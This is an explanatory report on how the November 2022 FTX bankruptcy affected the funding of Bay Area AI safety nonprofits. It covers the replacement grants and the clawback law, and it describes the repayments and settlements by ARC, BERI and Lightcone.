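# Berkeley and San Francisco AI safety groups after the FTX collapse, November 2022 to 2023

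## What did Bay Area AI safety groups stand to lose when FTX failed?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019 and ran. He promised to give away nearly all of his fortune. In February 2022 FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, which made grants for work on humanity's long-term prospects. Within months the fund was a major donor to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Many of the AI safety groups that lost a donor that week worked in Berkeley or San Francisco.

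The groups stood to lose money that the fund had promised but not yet paid. Money already in their accounts was also at risk, because a bankruptcy court might order them to return it. They also lost the grants they had expected to apply for in 2023 and later. This may well have been the largest loss, though nobody can put a firm figure on it.

### The groups and their donors

Berkeley had drawn people worried about AI for years before FTX existed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, worked there, and so did many rationalists, members of the community around the website LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit project that runs LessWrong, had opened a shared workspace in the city in August 2021.

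By 2022 several younger groups had joined them in Berkeley. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did theoretical work on making AI systems follow human intentions. Redwood Research and FAR AI ran technical research programmes, and AI Impacts surveyed researchers about when machines would outperform people. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) handled hiring and purchases for university research groups. SERI MATS, a training programme, paired new researchers with mentors. The Center for AI Safety had its office in San Francisco, as did Anthropic, a company that builds large AI models and studies their safety. Ought, a Bay Area nonprofit, was using language models to build a research assistant called Elicit.

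Much of the groups' money came from effective altruists, who try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. As Kahn (2022) explained in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, effective altruists reasoned that far more people may live in the future than live now, so preventing an extinction could do more good than almost anything else a donor might fund. They counted AI among the possible causes of extinction, along with pandemics and nuclear war, but also thought that a well-behaved AI might help with the other dangers. Many rationalists had reached a similar view of AI by arguing about how a very capable machine would behave, and the two communities overlapped heavily in Berkeley.

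Bankman-Fried belonged to the movement and attributed his career to its idea of "earning to give," which means taking a highly paid job to donate the pay. Fortune (2022) put his peak wealth at more than $22 billion.

He was not the only rich donor. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave through Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2022 grants included $2.179 million for ARC and $1.274 million for Redwood Research, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. So at least some of the local groups had another source of money. *Alignment grantmaking is funding-limited right now*, written after funding had tightened, describes an earlier time when grantmakers could pay for every project they found promising and still have money left over. The hard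 part then was finding people to fund.

### How the Future Fund gave money

The FTX Future Fund (2022) said in its launch announcement that it would distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Its chief executive was Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. The rest of the first team were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. A university administrator who asked for the foundation's postal address received a suite number on Center Street in Berkeley.

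The FTX Future Fund mainly wanted to test ways of giving money away quickly, and it began with an open call. Applicants had three weeks, more than 1,700 applied, and the fund backed 69 of them with about $26 million. Most applicants heard back within roughly two weeks. In its progress report that summer, the fund said it was somewhat disappointed with the result (FTX Future Fund, 2022). The staff had hoped to attract founders from outside, but most of the applications they liked came from people already in effective altruism or already working on the fund's chosen topics. The new money was therefore going largely to people who already knew one another, so they would all lose funding at the same time if FTX failed.

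The staff were happier with regranting. The fund gave over 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and paid them based partly on the volume and quality of the grants they found. The staff checked each recommendation for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, although more than half of the regrantors had not yet made any. The staff also chose 25 recipients directly and gave them about $73 million, the largest share of the money.

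Some of these FTX payments bought stakes in companies. The fund invested $10 million in a vaccine developer and $1 million in a prediction-market start-up. The nonprofits in Berkeley received grants.

AI safety depended on regrantors more than most of the fund's other areas did. They accounted for 60 of its 76 AI grants and about $11 million of the roughly $20 million awarded. Many of the grants were small, and researchers living on them needed the next grant as much as the money they already had. The small grants included $37,500 for one person's research on AI safety, $42,600 for another's salary and computing, and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for students, most of whom were to spend a summer on AI safety.

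The fund encouraged people to think big. At launch, it called for "massively scalable" projects, which it defined as ones that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also asked applicants how much their project could usefully spend per year at its largest. Fast approvals changed people's choices too. One regrantor read a paper by a Berkeley law student and recommended a grant for work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for the student to turn down a law firm. Several regrantors told the fund that the programme had made them, or the people they backed, more ambitious.

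Nobody has measured how much hiring or renting the Future Fund caused. But from what the fund had announced, a group planning for 2023 could reasonably assume a donor with up to a billion dollars a year that answered in three days. The group could not see how much money backed the announcement. ABI (2023), a digest of a Reuters report, points out that the fund never disclosed an endowment. It relied on the fortunes of four people, all tied to FTX.

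### The totals, and the figure of $530 million

By the end of June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The 41 largest, each $500,000 or more, made up $109 million of that, while 119 grants of under $50,000 totaled only about $2 million. Many of the people who lost a funder had therefore received relatively small sums from it. Kahn reported that the fund's pledges had reached $160 million by November.

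The June figure of $20 million for AI excludes some of the money given to Berkeley groups. The staff-led programme had made only one AI grant, for $5 million, so the $2 million it gave Lightcone must have been counted under another category, even though Lightcone housed and served AI safety researchers.

After the collapse, the New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I* (2022) reported a much larger figure, putting spending by Bankman-Fried and his colleagues on the dangers of AI at more than $530 million. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a summary of that reporting, breaks down the total, which covered more than 70 organisations and included money promised as well as money paid. Anthropic accounted for $500 million of it, and the Future Fund had earmarked about $30 million for AI safety.

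Bankman-Fried led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic. Investors received shares in return, so Anthropic did not depend on him for the next year's budget as a nonprofit might. The shares became part of the bankruptcy case. For the other groups, the relevant figure is the $30 million, and a good part of that went outside the Bay Area. Cornell University alone received $1.5 million for research on AI alignment.

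### What each group had received or expected

Figures are public for five of the local nonprofits. ARC published its own in *Funding from FTX* (2022). The figure for the Center for AI Safety comes from a court motion that FTX's new managers filed in October 2023. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported the motion, and PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* adds the months in which the money moved. The other three figures come from the Future Fund's progress report.

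| Group | Location | Known amount | Purpose | Position in November 2022 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | San Francisco | At least $6.5 million | No public detail | Paid between May and September 2022; unspent share unknown | Bloomberg Law, PYMNTS |
| Ought | Bay Area | $5 million | Building Elicit | Approved by June 2022; split between paid and unpaid unknown | FTX Future Fund |
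| Lightcone Infrastructure | Berkeley | At least $2 million | LessWrong, events, office space | Approved by June 2022; split between paid and unpaid unknown | FTX Future Fund |
| Alignment Research Center | Berkeley | $1.25 million | No public detail | Paid; most of it still in the bank | ARC |
| AI Impacts | Berkeley | Up to $250,000 | Repeating a survey of AI researchers | Approved by June 2022; split between paid and unpaid unknown | FTX Future Fund |

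These sums add up to about $15 million, of which more than two-fifths is the Center for AI Safety's share. The total is a minimum because the Future Fund kept approving grants after June, and its progress report would not show anything that Lightcone, Ought or AI Impacts received in the second half of the year.

The size of a group's FTX grant is a poor guide to how badly the collapse hurt it. ARC had spent little of its $1.25 million and wrote that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy granted it the same amount in November 2022. ARC thought other organisations were in a harder position, especially those that had already spent FTX money on projects they would not otherwise have started. Such a group had no money left to return if the FTX estate (the bankrupt companies under new management) asked for it, and no obvious donor for the following year. A group with a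 committed grant, one that the fund had promised but not fully paid, might already have hired people in expectation of money that was not going to arrive.

Part of Lightcone's grant paid for office space that other organisations used, so a cut to Lightcone's budget would also affect researchers who had never applied to the Future Fund.

BERI's direct exposure was small. It had a $100,000 award for a second operations employee and the job of administering a $155,000 grant for a machine-learning competition. At the University of California, Berkeley, two labs had larger awards for AI safety research, with $800,000 for Anca Dragan's and $600,000 for Sergey Levine's.

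The Future Fund's public lists, as they stood in late July 2022, show no grants to Redwood Research, FAR AI or SERI MATS. This is weak evidence that they received nothing from the fund, because the lists had only 112 entries, fewer than half of the 262 grants and investments the fund had made by June, and they stop more than three months before the collapse. SERI MATS did have a documented donor in the Long-Term Future Fund, which is separate from the Future Fund and had no direct affiliation with FTX. *Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (Bergal, 2023) lists $316,000 for SERI MATS in June 2022.

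### The week of the collapse

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of the balance sheet of Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Much of Alameda's wealth was in FTT, a digital token that FTX had created. If people lost faith in FTX, the token's price would fall and Alameda's assets would lose value. Customers began to withdraw their money. FTX could not pay them all because it had spent, invested or given away much of what they had deposited.

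Some senior FTX staff soon understood that the problem was worse than a brief cash shortage, from which a sound company can recover. One executive described "a big, gaping hole in customer assets" to the Financial Times in *‘Sam?* (2023). The leadership split. Bankman-Fried and his circle in the Bahamas phoned investors while a group in New York prepared for failure.

A rescue seemed possible on Tuesday 8 November 2022, when Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, signed a letter of intent to buy FTX, according to Ryan's *The (Swift) Rise and Fall of the FTX Empire*. Binance pulled out the next day. Fortune, citing the Financial Times, reported that FTX's main international exchange had $900 million in assets against $9 billion in liabilities. In November 2023, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts.

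The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November. Beckstead and four colleagues published their letter, *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned* (Beckstead, 2022), on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that paid for their grants, and that if FTX's leaders had engaged in deception or dishonesty, they condemned it in the strongest possible terms. Readers replied with many questions about what the movement's leaders had known.

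*Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) quoted the team as "devastated" that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor." The team did not publish a list of those grants or a total. Having left the fund, they could help grantees only in a personal capacity, and they said they were looking for ways to do so. FTX filed for bankruptcy the following day, Friday 11 November.

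## Who replaced the money, and what was cut?

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 because, Beckstead and colleagues wrote, they could no longer process grants. Grantees turned to the remaining donors, but the largest, Open Philanthropy, paused most new "longtermist" commitments the same day. Holden Karnofsky announced the pause, which applied to grants intended to protect humanity's long-run future, including those for AI safety, pandemic prevention and the growth of effective altruism.

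Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but Karnofsky now had to consider many projects that FTX would otherwise have funded. A fall in Meta's share price had already shrunk Moskovitz's fortune, and the longtermist community kept growing. The staff would have to turn down a larger share of applications, and they wanted about a month to work out how much larger. In the meantime they would honour existing promises, protect core grantees from serious disruption and make some urgent grants, especially small ones, but many other applicants would have to wait.

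### Emergency money

On 13 November, Nonlinear, a small nonprofit that supported AI safety projects, invited applications from Future Fund grantees who could get by with less than $10,000 of bridge funding, which keeps a person or group going until they find a longer grant (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*). The form took under ten minutes to complete. Nonlinear had received $250,000 from the Future Fund but kept that money out of the scheme. It used other funds, the founders' own money and gifts from people who were earning to give. It described its budget as small but gave no total, and it later closed the form and sent people to the larger funders.

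On 16 November, less than a week into its pause, Open Philanthropy opened its own call, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. It invited people whom the Future Fund had paid only in part or not at all, and people who had received their money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. The staff added that groups afraid to pay salaries out of FTX money should apply too. Applicants could submit their old Future Fund proposals with almost nothing new.

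Open Philanthropy's staff would judge these applications by the same standard as any others, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and they warned that a sizeable fraction might be rejected. One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would instead promise to cover any clawbacks, the demands that a bankruptcy estate can make for money already paid out, which might have cost less than replacing grants. The staff did not expect to offer this. Another reader pointed out that it could backfire, because an estate has more reason to sue a small grantee if a rich donor has promised to cover the claim.

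Open Philanthropy reports $753,162 in grants to individuals who needed to change careers after the fund collapsed. It lists grants to organisations among its other grants, so the total for the call is unknown. Five months later, a reader asked under the announcement how many grants the call had produced, and nobody replied there. Other large donors may have provided some of the money, since Open Philanthropy let them contribute or, with the applicants' permission, take over particular kinds of applications.

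On 21 November, High Impact Professionals announced a job-matching service for people who had given up on a new grant (*A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees*, 2022). The service offered no money, but grantees could describe their skills and availability, and staff passed the details to organisations that were hiring. About five months later, High Impact Professionals was asked how many people had found work and did not know.

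The largest emergency budget with a published figure belonged to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Earlier in 2022 it had given about 20 volunteers a combined $4 million to grant, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. The volunteers could approve grants at any time, without waiting for SFF's regular rounds. Evaluators later judged the grants' quality, and each volunteer's budget grew or shrank accordingly. After the collapse Tallinn doubled the volunteers' budgets. By early December they had about $10 million between them, according to *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, which SFF addressed to the many organisations that had written in. Some of this may have been money that SFF would have given in its next regular round anyway, in which case groups got it sooner but did not get more.

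SFF could only pay charities, or projects that a charity hosted. This mattered because many of the Future Fund's AI grants had been small regrants, often to individuals. An established Berkeley nonprofit could apply to both SFF and Open Philanthropy, while a researcher living on a $40,000 regrant could ask Nonlinear for a few months' rent, or apply to Open Philanthropy and wait.

### Open Philanthropy's new standard

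Open Philanthropy's pause lasted about seven weeks, until around the end of December 2022. Karnofsky did not announce its end until 30 January 2023, in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*.

To set the new standard, the staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would have chosen it when they could afford only one of the two. They sometimes split a grant, because a project's first million dollars might do much more good than its second. Then they divided the list into tiers.

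To set a budget, Open Philanthropy worked out how much it could spend each year if the money were to last 20 to 50 years. At a real return of 5%, spending 8% of the starting capital each year would use it up in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% would do so in about 50. It compared these amounts with the cost of funding everything down to a given tier and settled on tier 4 as the cutoff, with what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition." It could still fund a tier-5 grant that took little time to investigate and did not commit it for long.

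About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy granted over those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have qualified. He expected to discontinue more grantees than usual and to give them time to plan.

Open Philanthropy defined its funding cutoff by comparison with particular past grants but did not publish the ranking, so applicants could not see where the cutoff was. Several readers asked for the ranking, and Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone, was among those happy to have their own organisation's tier made public. Others thought readers would mistake a judgement of one grant for a judgement of the whole organisation.

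Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to stay flat or rise despite the higher standard, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. Under the new plan, spending could double before it reached a rate that would exhaust the capital in 20 years. One reader of the November announcement had urged Open Philanthropy to spend considerably more over the following year or so, while so many projects were in trouble. Some of the shortage in 2023 therefore resulted from Open Philanthropy's choice to keep money for later.

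### Two Berkeley budgets

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had hardly any gap in its funding. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave it $1.25 million for two years of general support, the same amount as its FTX grant. The equal amounts suggest that Open Philanthropy was deliberately replacing the FTX money, but its description of the grant does not mention FTX. Open Philanthropy had also funded ARC in March 2022, so the November grant may have been a renewal that it would have made anyway.

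Lightcone had a much harder year. It was renovating the Rose Garden Inn, the Berkeley hotel that became its event campus, Lighthaven. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising post from late 2024, Habryka recalled that FTX had never paid for the campus directly but had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. He had therefore not planned for the campus to cover its own costs.

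Lightcone spent about $10.5 million in the year before June 2023. It spent $6.25 million of that on the renovation, which added about $3.2 million to the property's value. The rest went to the shared offices and some housing ($2.25 million), LessWrong ($1.2 million), and administration and smaller projects ($800,000).

In June, Habryka asked donors for $3 million to $6 million to cover the next 12 months (*Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*). About $1.7 million would go to loan interest and the upkeep of the campus, $1.5 million to core salaries and $500,000 to projects such as books, prizes and a conference. The range was wide because FTX's creditors might ask for anything from nothing to $4 million. Habryka wrote that extra donations would mostly affect whether Lightcone continued to exist. If donations fell well short, the staff would rent out the campus more, and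 in the worst case they would default on the loan and sell the campus.

Open Philanthropy granted Lightcone $2.96 million over two years. $2.59 million of this was for LessWrong and exploring new projects, or about $1.3 million a year, close to what the website had been costing. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work, a last payment before Open Philanthropy stopped supporting it. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made fortunes in cryptocurrency, gave $1 million each in 2023. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000.

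Habryka later described 2023 as the year Lightcone went from an $8 million organisation to a $3 million one. FTX's collapse does not explain the whole fall. Lightcone's plan for the year after the appeal came to $3 million, net of $1 million in expected rent from the campus. Only $700,000 of the plan was for renovation, and the end of most of the building work accounts for about three-quarters of the drop from $10.5 million. The closure of the shared offices in March 2023 accounts for much of the rest. Lightcone still budgeted for nine core staff, but Habryka wrote of "massive cuts", and Open Philanthropy's grant, if spread evenly, covered only half of the smaller budget. Without Buterin and McCaleb, Lightcone would have needed to find another large donor quickly.

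### Programmes that ended, and their successors

The best-documented cancellation is the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, a competition for essays that challenged the fund's assumptions about AI. Arel (2022), in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, put the prize money at up to $1.5 million. Arel had already spent a couple of weeks on an entry and had planned to spend five more.

Open Philanthropy soon announced its own contest so that such work would not be wasted. The contest had different judges and rules, and it offered $225,000, about 15% of the sum Arel mentioned, divided among six winners. It drew 135 entries, and Schukraft (2023) announced the winners that September.

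Regranting was a far bigger loss. The Future Fund (2022) had set aside more than $100 million for its regrantors, who had used about $31 million of it by June. Some of the rest might never have gone out, because the experiment was due to end in October 2022, a few weeks before the bankruptcy. But FTX's failure certainly ended any chance of a second round. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, wrote of a sense that such "freewheeling regranting" might be back.

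Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone launched in mid-2023, took over a little of the Future Fund's role. It planned to give away $5 million and promised decisions within 60 days. The money came from other funders and from Tallinn, who had been funding AI safety all along, so the program gave applicants another quick way to reach an existing donor. Lightcone only ran the process, and people who wondered why it was asking for donations while distributing $5 million had mistaken the money for its own.

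### How much of the shortage came from FTX?

By September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which had often paid for individual researchers and small projects, was short of money. Zhang, one of its grantmakers, described the fund in a public question session as "unusually funding-constrained." One team member estimated that its grant volume had grown about fivefold in one to two years, especially in the previous eight months. Half of applicants heard back within about a month, but long waits for some raised the average to about two months. Many of the stronger applications came from participants in SERI MATS, the Berkeley training programme, who wanted to continue research they had begun there.

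Some of the extra applicants were people who had lost Future Fund money in the collapse and were applying elsewhere. ChatGPT may also have increased demand. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and public interest in AI risk rose quickly. Lightcone Infrastructure attributes a peak in LessWrong's traffic in 2023 largely to ChatGPT and to two widely read articles by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. The release and the bankruptcy were so close together that the timing of the applications cannot show how much each contributed.

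Open Philanthropy raised its bar because FTX had gone, its own capital had fallen and more people wanted money, so the stricter standards are not a separate cause either. The fall in capital may be the easiest of these reasons to overrate. Open Philanthropy noted that Meta shares made up less of Moskovitz's portfolio than some people assumed, and its total giving kept growing. Berger reported more than $650 million of grants across all causes for 2022 in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, and Open Philanthropy later put its annual giving at more than $750 million.

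There were also too few people to give the money away. Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund and worked at Open Philanthropy, said in Zhang's question session that only one person at Open Philanthropy was then working full-time on technical AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy had no open application for such work. A good project could fail to get money from the richest donor in the field because nobody there had time to read about it. The Future Fund had avoided this problem by letting more than 100 regrantors look for projects, and when it failed, the field lost their work as well as the money.

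FTX's collapse probably explains most of the emergency in the winter of 2022–23, when grantees lost promised money within days. It explains less of the shortage in late 2023. By then Open Philanthropy was making grants again and Lightspeed had opened, but many more people were asking for money. In November 2023, *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* (Parikh, 2023) gave invented examples of the most promising applications that the fund was still turning down for lack of money.

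## Did the groups have to give back FTX money?

Some groups did. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) returned their grants, and Lightcone paid $1.7 million to end a lawsuit by the FTX estate. The estate also sought records from the Center for AI Safety, but it is unclear whether the center repaid anything. Many people with small grants kept them.

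It took two years to work out whether groups had to return FTX money. In the first days after the bankruptcy, grantees asked Open Philanthropy's managing counsel whether they could pay their rent or whether their organisation still existed. The counsel replied in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that nobody could yet say which grants the estate would pursue, and suggested that grantees use the wait to calm down before making big decisions.

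### What the law allowed

A company that is about to fail may pay its favourite creditors or give money away, which leaves less for its other creditors. US bankruptcy law therefore lets the managers of a bankrupt company claw back some of its earlier payments and share the money among the creditors. There are two main kinds of clawback claim.

A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy, which for FTX meant from about mid-August 2022. It is meant to stop a failing company from choosing which creditors get paid. Open Philanthropy's counsel expected the estate to ask for at least part of this money. But the estate could send a demand letter even if its claim was weak, and one reader had understood from lawyers that preference claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. This may be because a grant is not obviously a payment to a creditor.

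A fraudulent transfer claim can cover payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing, which includes everything the Future Fund ever paid out. Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code, printed in vLex's *11 U.S.C. § 548*, allows the estate to undo a payment if the company made it "with actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" the people it owed, or if the company was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. The word "fraudulent" refers to the company that paid, so a charity that knew nothing about the fraud can still lose the case.

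Charities have particular trouble showing that FTX received value for its money. Creditors could have sold computers that FTX bought for $100,000, but they could not sell the research funded by a $100,000 grant, however good it was. Readers of the counsel's post suggested that FTX had received a better reputation in return. Groups could also argue that FTX was still solvent when it made some of the grants, but solvency does not matter if the estate can show actual intent to defraud.

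A charity could have to repay the money even if it had already spent it. Under section 550, which FindLaw reproduces, a court can order the recipient to hand over the value of what it received.

Section 550 gives later recipients more protection than the first recipient. The estate cannot recover from a later recipient who gave value for the money, acted in good faith and did not know that the original payment was open to challenge. A landlord who took rent from an FTX-funded charity would fairly clearly be protected. It is less clear whether a researcher who received a smaller grant from that charity would be, because it is not obvious what counts as giving value for a grant.

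The Future Fund's own grantees may also have counted as second recipients, because their money came through the FTX Foundation, which had not joined the bankruptcy. A commenter under *Process for returning FTX funds announced* (2022) thought the estate could still reach them by first making a claim against the foundation, several of whose directors had taken part in the fraud, and then tracing the money to the grantees. When the estate later sued Lightcone, it also named the foundation as a defendant.

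### Why the law on charitable gifts did not help

Congress had already given charities some protection in the *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998*. As Payne and St. Amand explain, a charity can keep a gift of up to 15% of the donor's gross income for that year, or a larger one if it fits the donor's usual pattern of giving.

However, the act covers only gifts by a "natural person", meaning a human being, and the FTX grants came from companies and a foundation. Even if the act had covered those grants, the estate could still have recovered any that the donor made with intent to defraud. Church Law & Tax notes that the act changed only the rule about payments for less than equivalent value.

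Habryka thought Congress should have included corporations and foundations in the safe harbour. A commenter who knew bankruptcy law well replied that any safe harbour large enough to protect the Future Fund's grants would be unreasonable. Most people would rather their money went to charity than to their creditors, so the owners of a failing company would have a reason to give away as much as possible before it collapsed. Lightcone had received all its FTX money within about seven months. I find it hard to see how a law could have protected that money without also protecting a deliberate last-minute giveaway.

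### Was it right to keep the money?

Grantees also had to decide whether they ought to return the money before a court made them. Within weeks, ARC wrote that its $1.25 million "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors" and set the money aside until it could find a responsible way to return it. ARC added that it might reconsider if the customers unexpectedly got all their money back.

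The first argument for returning the money is that FTX's customers never agreed to fund AI safety. The commenter who answered Habryka pointed out that a charity had at least advanced its mission with an FTX grant, while the victims had received nothing. Keeping the money may also reward the theft. If FTX's leaders took customers' money partly to pay for causes they cared about, they got some of what they wanted whenever a grantee continued the work.

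However, most grantees had acted in good faith and done what they promised. An individual who had lived on a grant for six months and then had to repay it would, in effect, have worked those months for nothing. Some grantees had given up jobs or moved abroad. A nonprofit has a weaker claim to this kind of sympathy, since it exists to spend money on its cause and does not lose wages when it repays a grant. But if it has already spent the grant, it has to find the money elsewhere.

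Repaying FTX money usually means taking it from another good cause. GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through another nonprofit and passed it on to those charities in May 2022. The FTX estate proposed that GiveWell and the other nonprofit each repay half, minus costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, so the money came from donors who had never dealt with FTX. In return, the estate agreed not to pursue the charities that had received the FTX money.

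This is a good reason to be lenient with groups that had spent their grants. It is a much weaker reason for groups that still had FTX money in the bank, because they could return it without cancelling anything they had promised.

### What ARC, BERI and the Center for AI Safety did

In December 2022 FTX's new managers invited recipients to return the money voluntarily and warned that they would sue those who did not, with interest from the date of the suit. *Process for returning FTX funds announced* advised grantees to get a written release when they repaid, because without one they might face a second claim for the same grant. According to ABI, some researchers were trying to repay before anyone could order them to.

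ARC waited until 2024 to return its grant, minus legal and administrative expenses. BERI returned its FTX funds through a settlement and told other grantees the outcome because many of them might face the same demand. One reader thought this was a good decision both ethically and strategically.

In October 2023, the FTX estate asked the court for a subpoena to obtain the Center for AI Safety's payment records and contracts, Bloomberg Law reported. The estate told the court that the centre had rejected its earlier requests, according to PYMNTS. A request for records is an early step and does not show that the centre owed the money or did anything wrong. It is unclear how the dispute ended.

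### Lightcone and the Rose Garden Inn

Lightcone had a harder time than ARC because it had spent its grants, and because it was buying a hotel when FTX collapsed.

FTX's companies and foundation sent money on six dates between 3 March and 3 October 2022. About $4 million was grants. The other $1 million was a deposit on the Rose Garden Inn. FTX paid half in July and half in August to a title company, a firm that holds a buyer's money until a property sale is complete. Lightcone was supposed to make sure FTX got the deposit back once the purchase was financed.

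The sale closed for $16.5 million on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. According to the estate's later complaint, a company owned by Jaan Tallinn lent $20 million, enough for the purchase and $3.5 million of repairs and renovation. The deposit was now due back to FTX, but Habryka's contacts there had gone, and the title company could not reach anyone at the FTX company that had sent it.

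In 2023 the estate wrote to Lightcone, which left at least some of the letters unanswered. Habryka spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers and recalled that practically all of them advised waiting, because it was unclear whether the estate could settle such claims yet. He later called this advice "kind of a mistake". He thought "my lawyer told me so" was generally a bad excuse for immoral behaviour, but he did not feel very guilty about his own decision.

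Lightcone also had little money to give back. It had run out by early 2023, after paying for the renovation, and stayed in the red until around the third quarter. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing liabilities.

Lightcone eventually offered the estate a large part of its assets and cash reserves, which Habryka gave as "~$700k / ~$900k". This probably means $700,000 out of $900,000, since a commenter calculated that the offer was about 17.5 cents on the dollar, and $700,000 is 17.5% of $4 million. The estate rejected the offer without making a counter-offer.

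On 13 May 2024 the estate sued in the Delaware bankruptcy court (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). Apart from the FTX Foundation, it named three defendants: the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which was Lightcone's legal home; the company that had bought the hotel; and Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., a separate nonprofit that Habryka had set up for future projects. The new nonprofit had never done anything, and its bank account held the $50 he had deposited.

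The two sides disagreed about several facts:

| Subject | The estate's allegation | Habryka's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Total received | Almost $5 million | About $4 million; the other $1 million never belonged to Lightcone |
| Hotel deposit | A $1 million loan, with no record that Lightcone or CFAR repaid it | The title company still had the money, and Lightcone had tried to put it in touch with the estate |
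| Use of the grants | A material part of a $1.5 million grant from October 2022 went to Lightcone and the hotel | Almost all the grant money went on programmes FTX wanted to support, mainly the shared offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum |
| Letters in 2023 | Lightcone ignored attempts to contact it | Lightcone did not answer some of them, on lawyers' advice |

Habryka has the stronger argument about the deposit, if the title company did still have it. How Lightcone used the grants is harder to settle. The estate made its allegation "upon information and belief", which lawyers write when they suspect something but have not yet proved it. But the October grant was for general support, and if FTX paid for the offices, Lightcone could spend more of its other money on the hotel. Both sides also had something to gain from their version, because a link to the hotel would have given the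 estate a valuable property to pursue.

Lightcone Infrastructure had settled for $1.7 million by late 2024, so no court decided whether it had to give the money back. Lightcone described the settlement as around half of its FTX funding, but it was closer to 42% of the $4 million. Legal fees came to another 15%, or roughly $600,000. The dispute also took up most of Habryka's energy for a year and delayed his plans for a new research institute in Berkeley.

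Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million for the settlement, mostly as an advance on grants that Lightcone might receive later. When SFF's evaluators recommend money for Lightcone, Tallinn expects to pay only half of it until he has held back $1.29 million. If they recommended $1 million, for example, Lightcone would receive $500,000. Lightcone would get its full grants again only after they had recommended $2.58 million in total. The remaining $410,000 of the settlement was in effect a gift. Tallinn set the amount to be held back below $1.7 million because he thought that was fairer after the complicated negotiations.

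### How much the estate recovered elsewhere

Lightcone's settlement was much smaller than that of Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and other effective altruism projects. They paid back $26.8 million. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* reported that this was all the money they had received from FTX in 2022. The estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019 in exchange for $22.5 million from the American charity. A commenter under a post by Habryka thought the charity had probably concluded that it had no workable defence for keeping the 2022 money.

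Recipients do not always have to repay the full amount in a bankruptcy. After Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, the trustee recovering money for the victims accepted about 58% from the charity Hadassah so that a nonprofit hospital would not have to close. He also dropped or decided not to bring 533 claims because of hardship. Lightcone's share was lower, but legal fees brought its total cost to well over half of its grants.

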